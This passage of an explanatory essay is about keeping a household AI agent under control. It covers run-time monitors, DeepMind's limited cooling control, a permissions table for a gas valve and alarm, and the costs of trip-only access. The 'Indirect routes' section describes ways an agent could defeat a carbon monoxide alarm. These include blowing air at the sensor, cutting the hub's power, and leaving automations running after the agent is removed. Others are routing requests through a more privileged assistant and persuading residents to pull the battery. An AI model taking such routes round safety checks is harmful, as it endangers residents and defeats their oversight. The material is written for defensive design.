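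Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover actions not covered by any other protection. For example, a designer can tell the model never to suggest that a resident switch off an alarm, even though the designer can't list every sentence that might persuade the resident to do it.

### A simple supervisor over a complex controller

The protections so far check what the agent asks for, but a system can also check what the equipment is doing. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for this in the 1990s, and Sha explained it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

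Simplex has three parts. A complex controller normally runs the equipment because it performs best. A simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it thoroughly. A monitor watches the equipment and switches control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the equipment safe. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had newer flight-control software and a simpler backup based on the older 747.

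The monitor has to act before the equipment reaches its limit. Suppose the air leaving the furnace must never exceed 90°C. With the burner on full, the temperature rises by at most 1°C a second, and the monitor checks it every five seconds. After the burner shuts off, the hot metal raises the air temperature by up to 8°C more. The monitor must therefore take over at 90 − 5 − 8 = 77°C, regardless of why the agent let the furnace get so hot.

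Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. They have to prove only that the monitor will detect trouble in time and that the simple controller can handle it, not that the complex controller is always right. This suits AI agents well, because nobody knows how to verify a large language model the way engineers verify a thermostat.

The US Air Force has used a related system in F-16 fighters since 2014. It takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot. Its designers made it wait until almost the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. People also switch off household alarms that sound too often.

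Simplex protects only against dangers that the monitor measures. The furnace monitor would keep the air below 90°C while carbon monoxide filled the house, so the family would still need the alarm. The monitor also needs its own temperature sensor and settings that the agent can't change. The simple controller must also be able to make the system safe. Turning off a burner is easy, but bringing a car to a stop on a motorway is much harder.

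Google's data centres are an early example of AI working under such limits. In 2016, its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to the operators. Two years later, DeepMind let the system control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system then checked those settings against limits set by the operators before applying them. Operators could take back control at any time, and conventional automation would then run the cooling.

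DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%. The operators had set narrow limits, accepting smaller savings for greater safety. The method was later used in ordinary buildings, and Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) reported savings of 9% and 13% at two sites in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. More recently, engineers have let language models control operating settings, subject to similar checks, as at the air-drying plant described earlier.

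DeepMind's experience is good evidence that AI can run important equipment usefully within fixed limits. The savings came from choosing better settings, and the system never needed the power to bypass the local checks, so this experience doesn't support letting the AI change those limits.

### Permissions for the house with the furnace

The household agent needs enough access to keep the family warm, save electricity and notice problems. The permissions in the table provide that access without letting the agent disable the alarm. They are for a home with a manual-reset gas valve and a car charger on a smart breaker.

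| Device | May read | May trigger | May restore | May change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide alarm | CO level, alarm state, battery and faults | A self-test, at a time the family has agreed | Nothing; residents silence and reset it by hand | Nothing |
| Gas valve | Whether it is open | Closing it | Nothing; a person reopens it by hand | Nothing |
| Breaker | Current, and whether it has tripped | Opening the car charger's circuit | That circuit, if the agent opened it and it hasn't tripped | Nothing, including trip settings |
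| Smart plug | Power use | Switching off plugs on an approved list | Plugs that the agent switched off | Nothing, including the list |
| Router | Whether the connection works | Nothing | The connection, by one restart a day and never during an alarm | Nothing |
| Notification filter | All messages | Extra warnings to the family | Messages that it has hidden | The priority of ordinary messages, but not of alarm messages |

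The strongest suitable protection differs by device. The manual-reset valve needs no software rule against reopening, and the alarm can connect through Matter alone. The alarm should also plug into an ordinary socket, which is cheaper than a smart one and removes the need for a rule about switching it off.

The agent should be able to switch off only those remaining smart plugs that are on an approved list. If the family buys a plug for a medical device and forgets to register it, the agent can't switch it off. With a list of forbidden plugs, the agent could switch it off until someone added it to the list.

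The breaker is the only device in the table where restoring power might directly hurt someone. A resident who wants to work on the car charger should first lock the breaker's handle off. Asking the family to approve every charge would be a poor substitute, because they would probably be tapping "yes" without checking the garage by the second month.

The home hub needs fixed rules for the router and the notification filter. Restarting the router interrupts phone alerts for a minute or two, although the alarm's horn still sounds. The alarm should send its messages straight to the family's phones, with a copy to the agent, so that the agent can add an explanation but can't delay the warning.

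The agent also needs its own account without administrator rights. If it uses the owner's account, it can do whatever the owner can, regardless of the permissions in the table.

### Indirect routes

A designer can find indirect ways an agent could defeat an alarm by listing what has to happen for the alarm to save someone. Air has to reach the sensor, the electronics need power, the horn has to be audible or a message has to arrive, and somebody has to believe the warning and leave. The designer can then check which of the agent's tools could interfere with each step.

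An agent could undermine a household gas alarm through permissions that may seem unrelated to it. A fan blowing fresh air at the alarm could dilute the gas around its sensor while gas built up in the bedrooms. Cutting power to the hub that relays the alarm's messages would leave the horn working but prevent warnings from reaching anyone who was out. An agent that orders household supplies could drop the alarm's replacement from the shopping list because the old one still seemed to work.

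The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a formal version of this exercise called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which is used to find dangerous interactions between parts that each work as intended. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, helped develop it. For a single home, someone with a list of tools and a floor plan could probably find most of the problems in an afternoon.

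The agent can also act through other software. It might write an automation that switches off a socket every night and keeps running after someone removes the agent. Or it might ask another assistant with wider permissions to do something the agent can't do itself. Security engineers call that assistant a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The hub should apply the agent's limits to every automation the agent creates, and check who originally made each request.

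The hardest thing to prevent is an agent persuading a person to disable a safety device. The agent could tell a resident that the alarm is faulty and suggest taking out the battery. Tool permissions don't cover this, because the agent only has to send a message. It could do so in good faith if it trusted the furnace's readings more than the alarm's.

The agent should be allowed to mention batteries so that it can remind the family to replace a dead one. A better rule than banning the topic would have the hub, not the model, send a fixed message whenever the alarm sounds, telling everyone to go outside and call for help. The agent could still contradict the message, so the family should agree beforehand to leave when the alarm sounds, whatever the agent tells them. This part of the design depends on the residents and on the model's training, because the agent has to talk to people to do its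 job.

### The cost and limits of trip-only permission

The table gives the agent trip-only permission over the gas valve. A mistaken closure is obvious, and the agent can't undo a correct one. The agent can also help by closing the valve if it notices a fault before the alarm sounds, for instance when a burner behaves oddly as a nearby exhaust fan starts.

How useful this is depends on how often the agent is wrong. CISA and its partners advise plant operators to compare how often an AI system is expected to raise false alarms with how often real problems occur. Real problems of this kind are rare in American homes. CPSC estimates 21 deaths a year, and roughly 60 million homes heat with gas.

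If all those homes had an agent, and each agent wrongly closed the valve once every 20 years, there would be 3 million false closures a year. Even if the agents prevented every death, that would be more than 140,000 false closures for each life saved. If each one required a $150 visit to check and relight the appliances, the total cost would be about $21 million per life saved. US agencies typically value preventing a death at somewhat more than $10 million, so the benefit would cover that cost only if each agent wrongly closed the valve no more than about once every 40 years.

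The estimate leaves out the illnesses the agent would prevent, which strengthen the case for closing the valve, and the harm of cold houses, which weakens it. It also assumes that homes with an agent are as dangerous as the average home. They may well be more likely to have a working alarm, in which case the agent would save fewer lives.

If the agent is only slightly suspicious, it can turn off the furnace through the thermostat, open a window vent and ask someone to look, which would be much less disruptive than closing the valve. It should close the valve only when the evidence is strong or the alarm is already sounding. The home system shouldn't block further closures after an unnecessary one, because the next might be needed, but it should tell the owner how often unnecessary closures happen.

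Trip-only permission is also suitable only when stopping is safe. It would be wrong for a fire pump, a vehicle immobilizer, or the socket that powers an alarm. The agent should be able to restore power to that socket but not cut it. Locks are a less clear case, because locking a door is usually harmless, as LOQED's rule requires, but an agent could lock a child outside on a freezing night.

Trips can also weaken protection indirectly. If an agent tested the alarm every day, the family would learn to ignore it. Repeated false closures might lead the owner to replace the manual-reset valve with a motorised one, which the agent could then reopen. Anyone who took control of the agent could also shut off the heating in January, although they still couldn't silence the alarm.

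The agent's trigger also needs to be separate from the safety device's. If the alarm and the agent both close the valve through the same hub, a crash there could block both commands. The alarm should have its own wire to the valve, and either signal should be enough to close it. The agent must not be able to override the alarm with a "stay open" signal.
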